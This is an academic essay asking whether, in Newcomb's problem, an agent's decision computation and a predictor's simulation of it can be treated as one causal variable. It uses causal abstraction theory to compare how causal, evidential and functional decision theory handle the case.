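# Treating an Agent's Computation and a Predictor's Simulation as One Causal Variable

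## What is to be merged, and what would merging decide?

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. One of its longest-running disputes concerns Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment devised by the physicist William Newcomb. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, set the contents of the opaque box and left. She put in $1,000,000 if she expected one-boxing and nothing if she expected two-boxing.

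Nozick supposes that the prediction is "almost certainly" correct. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the predictor a record of 99% accuracy and let dollars stand for utility, the measure of how much the agent wants an outcome. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
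| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The story doesn't say how the predictor makes her prediction. Suppose she simulates the agent by copying the agent's way of deciding onto a computer, entering a description of the boxes and reading off the answer. Two physical processes then carry out the same computation, one on the predictor's computer yesterday and one in the agent's head today. The agent is advised to take both boxes if a causal model represents these processes with two variables, and to leave the $1,000 behind if it represents them with one.

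The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same feature without a predictor. An agent and her psychological twin must each cooperate or defect without communicating, and each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, both receive $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The table above also gives the agent's payoffs in this problem if its columns are relabeled "twin cooperates" and "twin defects". The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same. José Luis Bermúdez has disputed this, and Céspedes's *There are replicas and replicas* (2013) defends Lewis.

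### What the three theories recommend

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by its effects. The agent's choice cannot change what is already in the box, so the probability *p* that the box is full is the same whatever she does. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing, and by the same reasoning it recommends defecting against the twin, whose choice the agent cannot influence. People who follow this advice tend to leave with $1,000, while one-boxers tend to leave with $1,000,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the usual reply, that the problem rewards irrationality. A causal decision theorist can grant that it would be wise to cultivate a one-boxing disposition in advance and still hold that one-boxing is a mistake once the boxes are in place.

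Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by what it is evidence for. Given that the agent one-boxes, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, for an expected value of $11,000. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, as it would for any predictor more than 50.05% accurate. It also recommends cooperating with the twin, since the agent's cooperation is excellent evidence that the twin cooperates too. The standard objection is that EDT counts correlations even when the agent's act cannot affect the outcome, as in the smoking lesion, an imaginary case where one bodily condition causes both cancer and a taste for smoking.

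Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent treats her deliberation as computing a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would have the best consequences. When she imagines the output "two-box", she imagines the predictor's model of her producing it too, so she expects the box to be probably empty. Her expected payoffs are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under EDT, and she one-boxes. She cooperates with her twin because if her function outputs "defect", both of them defect. She does not believe that any signal travels from her act back to the prediction. In the smoking lesion case she smokes, because the lesion does not compute anything about her choice. FDT therefore needs a relation between act and prediction that is stronger than correlation but does not require either to influence the other.

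### Causal models and interventions

The disagreement becomes easier to locate once the problem is in the form of a structural causal model. Such a model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, consists of variables together with equations that state how each variable depends on its immediate causes. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, gives a small example with three variables, each of which takes the value 0 or 1:

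X = 1
Y := 1 − X
Z := max(X, Y)

In the second part of the work, McDonald illustrates variables of this kind with a story. X is 1 if Suzy throws a rock, Y is 1 if Billy throws one, and Z is 1 if the window shatters. Under the second equation, Billy throws only if Suzy does not. Under the third, the window shatters if at least one of them throws. The right side of each ":=" determines the left side, not the reverse. In the actual case, Suzy throws, Billy does not, and the window shatters.

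An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing that variable's equation and leaving every other equation alone. To find out what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown, we replace X = 1 with X = 0 and solve the equations again. Billy then throws, and the window still shatters. If we instead want to know what would have happened if Billy had thrown regardless, we replace his equation with Y = 1. Suzy still throws, because intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes.

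One can also intervene on both variables at once, setting X = 0 and Y = 0, and the window survives. As long as Billy's equation stands, the two throwers never both hold back, so someone who only watched would never see this combination. The model allows it because each thrower has a separate variable with its own equation, which an intervention can replace.

In this framework, a CDT agent treats her own act as an intervention, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Meek and Glymour in 1994. She replaces the equation for her act with each option in turn, works out the consequences, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The act's causes, and anything else that is not one of its effects, stay the same.

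### Functions, algorithms and runs

"The same computation" can mean the same function, the same algorithm or the same run, and the argument needs to distinguish them. A function pairs inputs with outputs. Addition pairs 6288 and 1048 with 7336. A function has no location, and nothing can happen to it. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting the output from the input, and many algorithms can compute the same function. A child who adds column by column and a machine that starts at 6288 and counts up 1,048 times both get 7336. A run is one physical process that carries out an algorithm at a particular place and time. Runs have causes and effects, and they can go wrong. If a cosmic ray hits a calculator while it is adding 6288 and 1048, the calculator may display 3159, but the sum is still 7336.

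In Newcomb's problem, the decision function maps a description of the agent's situation to an act. The agent's deliberation is one run of an algorithm for that function, and the predictor's simulation is an earlier run. Writers on FDT do not always distinguish function, algorithm and run. Yudkowsky and Soares speak mostly of a function, while Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, speak of a decision algorithm with many instantiations and allow that a twin may run only a close approximation of it. A predictor also does not have to simulate the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that she may use a mental model or notes on scratch paper instead. The case for merging is strongest when the predictor runs a faithful simulation, because both runs then carry out the same algorithm.

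Merging would combine the two variables that record the results of the agent's computation and the predictor's simulation. Nobody proposes that the two runs are one event, since they happen on different days and in different materials, and someone could unplug the predictor's computer without touching the agent.

### Two calculators

FDT itself links the two runs through the function they both compute. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two well-functioning calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If 6288 + 1048 is entered on both, anyone who reads 7336 on one display can be fairly sure of what the other shows, even if the machines differ in design and no signal passes between them. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function.

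On their account, two calculators can agree without a common cause, although any two on Earth share a good deal of history. If humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, on different sides of the universe, their calculators would still agree, with no shared causal history to explain it. Their account also distinguishes this relation, subjunctive dependence, from coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would have left the Tokyo one pink. Physical causation counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies the Paris calculator's display depends on its output both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else had it displayed something else.

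The agent needs to know more than that the two outputs agree. She has to ask what would happen if her decision function had a different output, but a function's output on a given input is logically necessary. If the function yields "one-box", supposing that it yields "two-box" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason with them. They regard the difficulty as technical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. They also say that perhaps the largest open problem for their theory is how to work out from observation and experiment which things subjunctively depend on which.

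FDT's formal theory uses the machinery of interventions and assumes that someone has supplied a suitable graph. In its graph for Newcomb's problem, a variable for the output of the decision function is upstream of both the act and the prediction, and the agent intervenes on that variable. Soares and Levinstein summarize this as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." The act and the prediction keep their separate variables, and a logical variable is added to a model whose other variables are all physical. Merging instead removes a variable from the model and adds none.

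### Two variables or one

To see what this would do, take a deterministic agent and a perfect simulation. Let D be the state of the agent's decision-making machinery at the time when the predictor copied it, with D = 1 if that machinery leads to one-boxing and D = 0 if it leads to two-boxing. Let A be the output of the agent's run and S the output of the simulation, coded in the same way, and let V be the agent's payoff in dollars. With one variable for each run, the model is:

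A := D
S := D
V := 1,000,000 × S + 1,000 × (1 − A)

The last equation reproduces all four cells of the payoff table. It also fits the twin prisoner's dilemma if S stands for the twin's output and 1 means "cooperate". If the agent treats her act as an intervention, setting A to either 1 or 0 replaces the first equation and leaves S at whatever value D gives it. The first term of V is then the same in both cases, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.

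Next, let a single variable M stand for the output of both runs:

M := D
V := 1,000,000 × M + 1,000 × (1 − M)

Setting M = 1 gives $1,000,000 and setting M = 0 gives $1,000, so one-boxing comes out $999,000 ahead. The two calculations differ only in the number of variables. In both, the agent replaces an equation, follows the effects forward and compares payoffs, as CDT prescribes. She does not treat her act as evidence or have to imagine arithmetic coming out differently.

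The classic argument for two-boxing also depends on that number. Two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, where the agent's act changes but the prediction stays fixed. The merged model rules out this comparison because it leaves only two cells, $1,000,000 for one-boxing as predicted and $1,000 for two-boxing as predicted. The two sides disagree even when the predictor is infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Howard Sobel, holds that an agent who one-boxes before a certainly accurate predictor would still have done better by taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that holding the prediction fixed while the act changes is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They add that each way of constructing hypothetical choices has its own notion of dominance.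 Sobel's comparison and the calculator comparison start from opposite assumptions about whether the agent's and the predictor's outputs can differ in the relevant sense.

The general rules for building causal models give only limited guidance. McDonald reports a consensus that different variables must stand for distinct things, roughly those that are logically, conceptually and metaphysically independent of each other. Otherwise an intervention could represent something impossible. A related but less widely accepted condition requires that every combination of values be possible. What counts as possible, however, depends on what is held fixed. McDonald illustrates this with a train approaching a fork. If there is only one train, it cannot be on both tracks at once, so "left track occupied" and "right track occupied" are not distinct, but they are distinct if there could have been a second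 train.

In Newcomb's problem, ordinary causal reasoning recommends two-boxing if the agent's computation and the predictor's simulation are two variables, and one-boxing if they are one. The number of variables depends on which cases the model has to cover. If it has to cover a cosmic ray striking the agent's brain but not the simulation, the outputs can differ and each needs its own variable. If it has to cover only faultless runs of one deterministic algorithm on one input, the outputs cannot differ, and a second variable would add no information. Causal abstraction, the theory of when a coarse causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one, gives a more exact way to state this dependence.

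## When may several low-level variables be treated as one?

Scientists often replace a detailed causal model with a coarser one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) uses the climate pattern El Niño as an example. The detailed model records wind speed and sea surface temperature at many points across the equatorial Pacific. The coarse model has one variable for the wind pattern and one for the temperature pattern, and El Niño is one value of the temperature variable. Many different wind maps correspond to the same value of the coarse wind variable. If two of these maps led to different temperature patterns, nobody could tell what setting the coarse variable would do. The climate modelers therefore required that setting this variable have a definite effect on temperature, whichever wind map brought it about.

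Causal abstraction relates a detailed, low-level model to a coarser, high-level one. A cluster is a set of low-level variables that together correspond to one high-level variable. A state assigns a value to every variable in a model, and a translation map, τ, turns low-level states into high-level states.

### Ninety-nine voters

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example about a vote. Ninety-nine people vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign for it can air one, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has 102 variables. A1 and A2 record whether each ad runs, X1 to X99 record the votes (1 for, 0 against), and T is the number of votes for the proposition. Background conditions, which the model takes as given, determine how each voter responds to the ads.

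The voters fall into three groups of 33, perhaps older wealthy voters, soccer moms and young singles. Members of the same group have the same probability of voting for the proposition, given which ads run. The high-level model has six variables. It keeps A1 and A2, replaces the individual votes with the number of votes for the proposition in each group (G1, G2 and G3), and replaces T with T′, which records only whether the proposition passed. The translation map adds up each group's votes and checks whether the overall total reaches 50. This discards a lot of detail, since the first group can vote in about 8.6 billion ways but G1 has only 34 possible values. About 573 million of those ways translate to G1 = 20.

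### The agreement condition

The high-level model is useful to the campaign only if it gives the right answers about interventions. There are two ways to get a high-level answer. The campaign's analyst can intervene in the low-level model and translate the state that results, or she can translate the intervention first and carry it out in the high-level model. Both routes must lead to the same state. In symbols:

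τ(L(u, i)) = H(u′, ω(i))

Here i is a low-level intervention and ω(i) is its high-level counterpart. L(u, i) is the state of the low-level model after intervention i under background conditions u, and H(u′, ω(i)) is the corresponding state of the high-level model. The high-level background conditions u′ depend only on u, so the analyst cannot adjust them to suit each intervention. The equation must hold for every u and every i in a specified set of allowed interventions. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call a general form of this equation "the fundamental rule of abstraction" and derive many of the published definitions from it.

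Suppose the campaign runs only the first ad. Under the actual background conditions, 20 members of the first group, 12 of the second and 19 of the third then vote for the proposition. In the low-level model T is 51, and this outcome translates to G1 = 20, G2 = 12, G3 = 19 and "passed". We can also translate the intervention first and then solve the high-level model. The intervention stays the same, because both models have the same ad variables. The high-level background conditions specify how many people in each group would vote for the proposition under each combination of ads, so the high-level equations also give 20, 12 and 19, and the proposition passes.

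A small change to the voting rules would break the agreement. Suppose voter 3's vote counts twice, so that the proposition needs 51 of 100 votes, and suppose that interventions on all 99 voters at once are allowed. Let 20 people in the first group and 15 in each of the others vote for the proposition. If voter 3 is among the 20, the proposition gets 51 votes and passes. If not, it gets 50 and fails. Both interventions translate to G1 = 20, G2 = 15 and G3 = 15, with the same background conditions, so the high-level model must give the same result for both. Beckers and Halpern warn against clustering variables into a sum when settings with the same sum have different consequences. They say clustering makes sense only if the low-level variables "work the same way" as far as the allowed interventions go.

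### Which interventions have a counterpart

The equation does not determine ω. If the modeler may choose it freely, two clearly different models can count as abstractions of each other, as Beckers and Halpern show with an example of two binary variables. They therefore define ω in terms of τ. For a low-level intervention i, they take every low-level state in which the variables that i sets have the values i gives them, and apply τ to each state. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states consistent with some high-level intervention j, then ω(i) = j. At most one j can meet this condition, and if none does, i has no high-level counterpart.

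The table applies this rule to the voters.

| Low-level intervention | Values of G1 consistent with it | High-level counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 to 33 | Do nothing |
| Run the first ad | 0 to 33 | Run the first ad |
| Set all votes in the first group, 20 of them for the proposition | 20 | Set G1 to 20 |
| Set voter 3's vote to "for" | 1 to 33 | None |
| Set the votes of voters 1 to 32 to "for" | 32 or 33 | None |

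The rule covers all combinations of values, including those the model's equations would never produce. So running an ad is consistent with every value of G1, even if the ad persuades nobody.

Setting voter 3's vote rules out the value 0 for G1 and leaves the other 33 values open. No high-level intervention does that, since setting G1 would leave only one value open and doing nothing would leave all 34. Beckers and Halpern call it "critical" that their example does not allow interventions on individual votes, because it is unclear which high-level intervention should correspond to setting voter 3's vote. Their original version allows interventions only on the two ads. Their rule also gives a counterpart to interventions that set all of a group's votes and to interventions on the total.

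### Disjoint clusters

In the voter example, each vote belongs to one group, and each group's count depends only on that group's votes. Beckers and Halpern call such an abstraction *constructive*. Its low-level variables divide into disjoint clusters, one for each high-level variable, possibly with some left over that the high-level model omits. The translation map consists of separate maps, each computing one high-level variable from its own cluster.

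Another of their examples lacks this structure. The low-level model describes an object by its velocity v, height h and mass m, and the high-level model describes it by its kinetic energy, ½mv², and potential energy, 9.81mh. Both energies depend on the mass, so the mass would have to belong to two clusters.

An object of any mass can have any pair of energies, given a suitable velocity and height. The states in which the mass is 2 kilograms therefore translate to all the high-level states, so the rule for matching interventions pairs setting the mass to 2 kilograms with doing nothing in the high-level model. But a one-kilogram object at a height of one meter, moving at one meter per second, has a kinetic energy of 0.5 joules and a potential energy of 9.81 joules. Setting its mass to 2 kilograms doubles both, whereas doing nothing in the high-level model leaves them unchanged, so the agreement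 condition fails. Beckers and Halpern therefore disallow interventions on mass alone. The two models agree if the only allowed interventions are doing nothing and setting mass, velocity and height together, and Beckers and Halpern consider the resulting abstraction sensible and useful.

### What "allowed" means

An intervention can be possible and still not be allowed. Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as those "that we care about for some reason or other", for example because they involve variables and values under our control. Beckers and colleagues also say that some interventions may not interest the modeler and others may not be feasible. The campaign can buy ads but cannot fill in ballots, so its analyst has good reason to consider only interventions on the ads.

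Beckers and colleagues also give a more technical reason for restricting the set. When a translation map combines variables, some low-level interventions are only part of an intervention on a high-level variable. For example, setting voter 3's vote is only part of an intervention on G1. The restriction keeps the interventions that the map can translate into high-level ones. The high-level model itself can have a similar problem. Pressure, volume and temperature are related by the ideal gas law, so it is unclear what it would mean to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant.

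An analyst can establish what people care about and what they can do before she chooses any clusters, but whether an intervention has a counterpart depends on the clusters she chooses. If she kept all 99 votes as separate variables, setting voter 3's vote would have a counterpart. Suppose the campaign also employs a canvasser who can visit voter 3 and persuade her. The canvasser can then carry out an intervention that has no counterpart among the group counts. She needs a model with a variable for voter 3, and it would not help to tell her that the intervention is not allowed because it lacks a counterpart.

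An abstraction can also leave out low-level interventions because they are rare. Someone who sets a room to 70°F does not usually consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest to reach that average. Beckers and colleagues say that excluding such rare cases is often the whole point of an abstraction. They also suggest a less drastic treatment, which gives each low-level intervention a probability of being the way someone carries out the high-level one. A heater with a fan, for instance, will most likely spread the warmth fairly evenly. Rare cases then get little weight in assessing the high-level model, but are not excluded.

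### Few interventions, few constraints

The high-level model must pass a test for each allowed intervention, so allowing fewer interventions makes it easier for the model to qualify. Beckers and Halpern give an extreme example under the loosest definition they consider, which lets the modeler freely choose ω and the probabilities of the background conditions. They take two unrelated models, allow no intervention except doing nothing, and give all the probability to a single set of background conditions in each model. If the translation map sends every state of one model to the state that the other is actually in, each model counts as a transformation of the other. They conclude that the high-level model faces very few constraints when few interventions are allowed or few background conditions have positive probability.

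Their stricter definition excludes this case because it requires every high-level state to be the translation of some low-level state and requires agreement under all background conditions. But a bad model can still qualify if the list of interventions is short. In the previous section's model of Suzy and Billy, the third equation, Z := max(X, Y), makes the window shatter if at least one of them throws.

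Compare this with a rival model that has the same variables and the same first two equations but replaces the third with Z := 1, so that the window shatters whatever the throwers do. Let τ leave every state as it is, and allow only interventions that set one thrower and leave the other to the usual equation. If either one holds back, the other throws, so the window shatters in both models under every allowed intervention and the agreement condition holds. Yet the rival model is wrong about what causes the window to shatter. Only an intervention that stops both throwers at once would reveal the mistake, and that intervention is not allowed.

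*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a related example, in which a high-level model loses a causal relationship between two of its variables but still satisfies the loosest definition of abstraction. Whether two models agree therefore always depends on which interventions are compared, and a claim that one is an abstraction of the other means little without a list of them.

For constructive abstraction, Beckers and Halpern require the two models to agree on every intervention that has a counterpart under τ, so the modeler no longer chooses the list of interventions. The rival model of the window then fails, because τ leaves every state as it is and stopping both throwers therefore has a counterpart. The voter example as first presented doesn't qualify because it allows interventions only on the ads, but they note that it is easy to extend. In the extended version, the models must also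 agree when someone sets the votes of whole groups, and they do, provided that each vote counts once. Setting voter 3's vote is still excluded because it has no counterpart under τ.

### Maps that leave some states out

Beckers and Halpern's map of states is total, meaning that it translates every low-level state, although their map of interventions can have gaps, as it does for voter 3. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to say when a physical system implements a computation. It defines both maps as "partial, surjective maps". Partial means that some low-level states may have no translation, and surjective means that each high-level state translates at least one low-level state. The paper's condition has the same form as before and applies to every intervention for which ω is defined. For constructive abstraction,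 the clusters are still disjoint, but the map for each cluster may be partial.

The difference is deliberate. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a longer technical work on which Geiger and colleagues draw, notes in a footnote that Beckers and Halpern require the map for each cluster to be total, while its own definition allows partial maps "for more flexibility".

A variation on the voter example shows what this flexibility can achieve. Suppose the analyst wants to represent each group as a bloc, using one variable that is 1 if the bloc votes for the proposition and 0 if it votes against. With a total map, she must also assign a value to a divided bloc, most naturally the value that matches its majority. If 17 members of the first bloc, 17 of the second and none of the third vote for the proposition, it gets 34 votes and fails. If everyone in the first two blocs and no one in the third votes for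 it, it gets 66 votes and passes. Both cases translate to 1, 1 and 0, so no high-level equation can give the right result for both.

With a partial map, she can translate a bloc's votes only when they are unanimous, so only two of the 8.6 billion ways a bloc can vote have a translation. The high-level model then needs only the equation that the proposition passes if at least two blocs vote for it, which is correct for every combination of unanimous blocs. The abstraction works because she has left out the cases in which members of a bloc vote differently.

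Even with a partial map, the analyst has to check whether those cases occur. Suppose she runs the first ad and one member of the first bloc votes differently from the rest. The resulting low-level state has no translation, so the left side of the agreement equation is undefined. *Causal Abstraction* then treats the equation as false, though it mentions other conventions, such as sending all untranslated states to one special value. Under its main convention, running the ad can be an allowed intervention only if the members of each bloc still vote the same way when the ad runs. To justify using the simpler model, the analyst has to know something about the voters, for example that the members of each bloc always follow a common instruction.

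Geiger and colleagues point out that their constructive abstractions always include the interventions that set a cluster to the values it would have had if the model had received a different input. In the bloc example, with the ads as inputs, such an intervention makes a bloc vote as it would have voted if other ads had run. If the bloc is united whichever ads run, no intervention of this kind divides it, so one that makes 17 members vote for the proposition and 16 against is of a different kind.

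The same exclusion is possible with a total map. The analyst can translate divided blocs by majority, or in any other way she likes, and allow only interventions that keep every bloc united. If the background conditions never divide a bloc either, she never uses those translations, and the two models agree. This satisfies Beckers and Halpern's general definition of abstraction but not their definition of constructive abstraction. Under majority translation, the intervention that makes 17 members of a bloc vote for the proposition has a counterpart, so constructive abstraction would require her to allow it.

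Whether the bloc model counts as a constructive abstraction of the votes therefore depends on the definition chosen. Lorenz and Tull report no consensus on which of the many related definitions is appropriate in which situation. Wentworth's *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, an online review of Beckers and Halpern's work, gives the shared idea as a requirement that the two models agree wherever both make a prediction. The bloc model makes no prediction about a divided bloc, which matters only if something the analyst has to consider could divide one.

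## Can the agent's run and the predictor's simulation be treated as one variable?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's run and the predictor's simulation are like a bloc with two members. A single variable for both would record "one-box" or "two-box", just as the variable for a bloc records "for" or "against". The analyst again has to decide what to do when the members differ. Each member has two possible outputs, so there are only four cases and we can check each one.

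### The detailed model

Suppose the agent is deterministic and the predictor simulates her perfectly. Let K be the code that the agent runs and the predictor copies, with K = 1 if it leads to one-boxing and K = 0 if it leads to two-boxing. As before, A is the agent's output and S is the simulation's. B is the amount in the opaque box and Y is the agent's payoff, both in dollars. Background conditions determine K, and the other equations are:

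A := K
S := K
B := 1,000,000 × S
Y := B + 1,000 × (1 − A)

The box has its own variable because someone could tamper with it after the prediction. An analyst who replaces the equations for both A and S can produce four combinations of values.

| Agent's output (A) | Simulation's output (S) | Opaque box (B) | Payoff (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one-box) | 1 (one-box) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0 (two-box) | 1 (one-box) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
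| 1 (one-box) | 0 (two-box) | $0 | $0 |
| 0 (two-box) | 0 (two-box) | $0 | $1,000 |

If nobody intervenes, the first row occurs when K = 1 and the last when K = 0. A synchronised intervention, which sets both runs to the same output, also produces one of these two rows. The middle rows are the split settings, which occur only if someone interferes with the agent's brain, the predictor's computer or both.

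Drawing one boundary around both runs has a precedent in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, an online post about two instances of an agent with the same source code. Calling running code an "agent" is an abstraction that keeps what the code maximizes and discards how the code calculates it. In the post, an abstraction is valid if the low-level details of separate components are independent given the high-level variables. For example, the motions of the plasma in two distant stars are independent given each star's mass, position and momentum. The agent abstraction is invalid if each instance of the code has its own boundary, because the discarded details are the same in both. A single boundary around both instances and their source code avoids this problem.

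The post acknowledges "huge glaring holes", chiefly that it is unclear why an agent should care about shared internal details when only the outputs affect her payoff. Another difficulty is that the model above includes a variable K for the code, and once we know K, learning one output gives us no further information about the other. Separate variables for A and S therefore pass the post's test, so the case for merging them has to rest on how the models behave under interventions.

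A cluster also has to fit into the surrounding causal structure. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call a clustering admissible only if no causal path leaves a cluster and comes back to it. A and S satisfy this condition. The simulation affects the box and the box affects the payoff, but neither the box nor the payoff affects the agent's output. The predictor fills the box between the simulation and the agent's run, but this creates no path back to the cluster because the agent cannot see inside the box.

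The condition fails in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher. In that version, the agent sees whether the box is full before she chooses, so her output can depend on the box's contents (B), which depend on the simulation's output (S). A single variable for both outputs would then be a cause of itself.

### One variable with four values

*Causal Abstraction* shows that three operations are enough to turn low-level variables into the variables of a constructive abstraction. Marginalization drops variables. Variable merge replaces each cluster of variables with one variable that keeps every combination of their values. Value merge then gives several of those combinations the same value, or leaves some out.

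Applied to A and S, variable merge gives a merged variable M with four values: (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0). The first number is the agent's output and the second is the simulation's. K, B and Y stay as they are, and the high-level equations are:

M := (K, K)
B := 1,000,000 × (second number in M)
Y := B + 1,000 × (1 − first number in M)

This is a constructive abstraction by Beckers and Halpern's definition. The clusters are disjoint and the translation map is total. Setting A to 0 and S to 1 gives the agent $1,001,000, and so does setting M to (0, 1). The other three settings match in the same way, whatever the value of K and whatever else the analyst does to K, B or Y.

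So the four-valued variable M can stand for both runs without excluding any split setting, which means it doesn't require the two outputs to match. This doesn't help a one-boxer, because if the agent could give M any value she liked, she would choose (0, 1), where she takes both boxes after the simulation has one-boxed. Nobody thinks she can arrange that combination at will. The high-level model also has no intervention in which she takes both boxes and the simulation keeps whatever output K gave it.

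### Two values and a total map

The argument for one-boxing needs an M with only two values. Suppose first that the map is still total. Then at least two of the four pairs must share a value of M, and setting A and S to either pair corresponds to setting M to the shared value in the high-level model. No two rows of the payoff table have the same payoff, so the low-level model gives the two pairs different payoffs. For given background conditions, the high-level model can assign only one payoff to the shared value, so the agreement condition fails.

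It fails for every total map with two values. There are seven ways to sort four pairs into two groups, and the table lists four of them. Each of the other three also puts one pair in a group by itself and the remaining three pairs in the other group.

| How the map assigns M | Payoffs when M = 1 | Payoffs when M = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| M is the agent's output | $1,000,000 or $0 | $1,001,000 or $1,000 |
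| M is the simulation's output | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | $0 or $1,000 |
| M is 1 if the outputs match | $1,000,000 or $1,000 | $1,001,000 or $0 |
| M is 1 if both outputs are "one-box" | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000, $0 or $1,000 |

Three values would not be enough either, because two pairs would still have to share one. With a total map, M needs all four.

These maps violate the requirement that the climate modelers placed on their wind variable, which Xia and Bareinboim call the abstract invariance condition. Two low-level values may share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects. *Causal Abstraction* uses an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo to show when merging values is harmless. A bird trained to peck at anything red will peck at both crimson and scarlet, so a model of its pecking can treat them as one value.

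Xia and Bareinboim say that analysts tend to assume the condition holds and can seldom check it, because they rarely have the true low-level model. The rules of Newcomb's problem specify the low-level model, so we can check the condition, and it clearly fails.

An analyst could still get a total map by also making the payoff coarser, so that Y records only whether the agent leaves with at least $1,000,000. The simulation's output alone determines that, so a map that gives M the value of S satisfies the agreement condition. But setting A then has the same high-level counterpart as doing nothing, because the agent's act no longer affects anything in the high-level model. The coarser payoff omits the $1,000 that gives her a reason to take both boxes.

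### Averaging over the pairs

Xia and Bareinboim propose another way to keep a total map, which they call a projected abstraction. Like the proposal about heating a room, it treats a high-level intervention as a random choice among the corresponding low-level interventions. Each low-level intervention is weighted by the probability of its value, given the high-level value and its causes.

The paper illustrates this with two companies that sell three kinds of insurance plan. Two of the plans are cheap, but a claim has a 90% chance of approval under one and a 10% chance under the other. One company sells the better cheap plan to 40% of its customers and the worse one to 10%. A customer who has a cheap plan from that company therefore has an 80% chance of having the better one, and a claim has a 74% chance of approval. At the other company the percentages are reversed, and the chance of approval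 is 26%. Because the chance of approval under a "cheap plan" depends on the company, the high-level model needs a direct arrow from the company to the approval, which the low-level model does not have.

We can apply the same method to Newcomb's problem with a map that gives M the value of the agent's output. Setting M to 1 becomes a lottery between (1, 1) and (1, 0), and setting M to 0 becomes a lottery between (0, 1) and (0, 0). The weights depend on K, and some are undefined in the exact model because two-boxing code never outputs "one-box". So suppose each run has an independent 1% chance of departing from the code.

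If K = 0, setting M to 1 has an expected payoff of $10,000 and setting it to 0 has an expected payoff of $11,000. If K = 1, the expected payoffs are $990,000 and $991,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both cases, as it is under CDT, because M has become another name for A. The box now depends directly on the code, just as approval came to depend on the company.

Weights that ignore K favor one-boxing instead. If the two codes are equally likely, then when the agent outputs "one-box", the simulation does too with a probability of about 98%. The expected payoffs are then $980,200 for M = 1 and $20,800 for M = 0. These are the conditional expectations that EDT uses. Xia and Bareinboim note that the weights can be chosen in many ways, and in Newcomb's problem that choice reproduces the dispute between CDT and EDT. Averaging keeps the split settings in the model, but the merged variable it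 produces doesn't settle the dispute in favor of one-boxing.

### Two values and a partial map

The analyst can instead leave the split pairs without a translation. Let the map send (1, 1) to M = 1 and (0, 0) to M = 0, and leave it undefined for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The high-level equations are then:

M := K
B := 1,000,000 × M
Y := B + 1,000 × (1 − M)

The model qualifies as a constructive abstraction under Geiger and colleagues' definition, which permits partial maps and considers only low-level interventions on whole clusters. If an intervention leaves A and S alone, both take the value of K and therefore match. If it sets both, it must give them the same value, because different values have no high-level counterpart. Every state that can result therefore has a high-level translation, with M equal to the shared value of A and S. Replacing A and S with M in the low-level equations gives the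 high-level ones, so the two models agree.

Suppose an agent's code leads to two-boxing, but someone sets both outputs to "one-box". In the low-level model, K is still 0, the box contains $1,000,000 and the agent gets $1,000,000. The high-level model gives the same result when M is set to 1.

Setting M to 1 yields $1,000,000 and setting it to 0 yields $1,000, so CDT's usual procedure recommends one-boxing, as it did in the earlier merged model without a box variable. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference between CDT and FDT using types and tokens, where a token is a particular instance of a type. They say that a CDT agent intervenes on the token "my action is *a*", while an FDT agent intervenes on the type. In the merged model the agent's token has no variable of its own, so an ordinary causal intervention sets both the agent's token and the predictor's.

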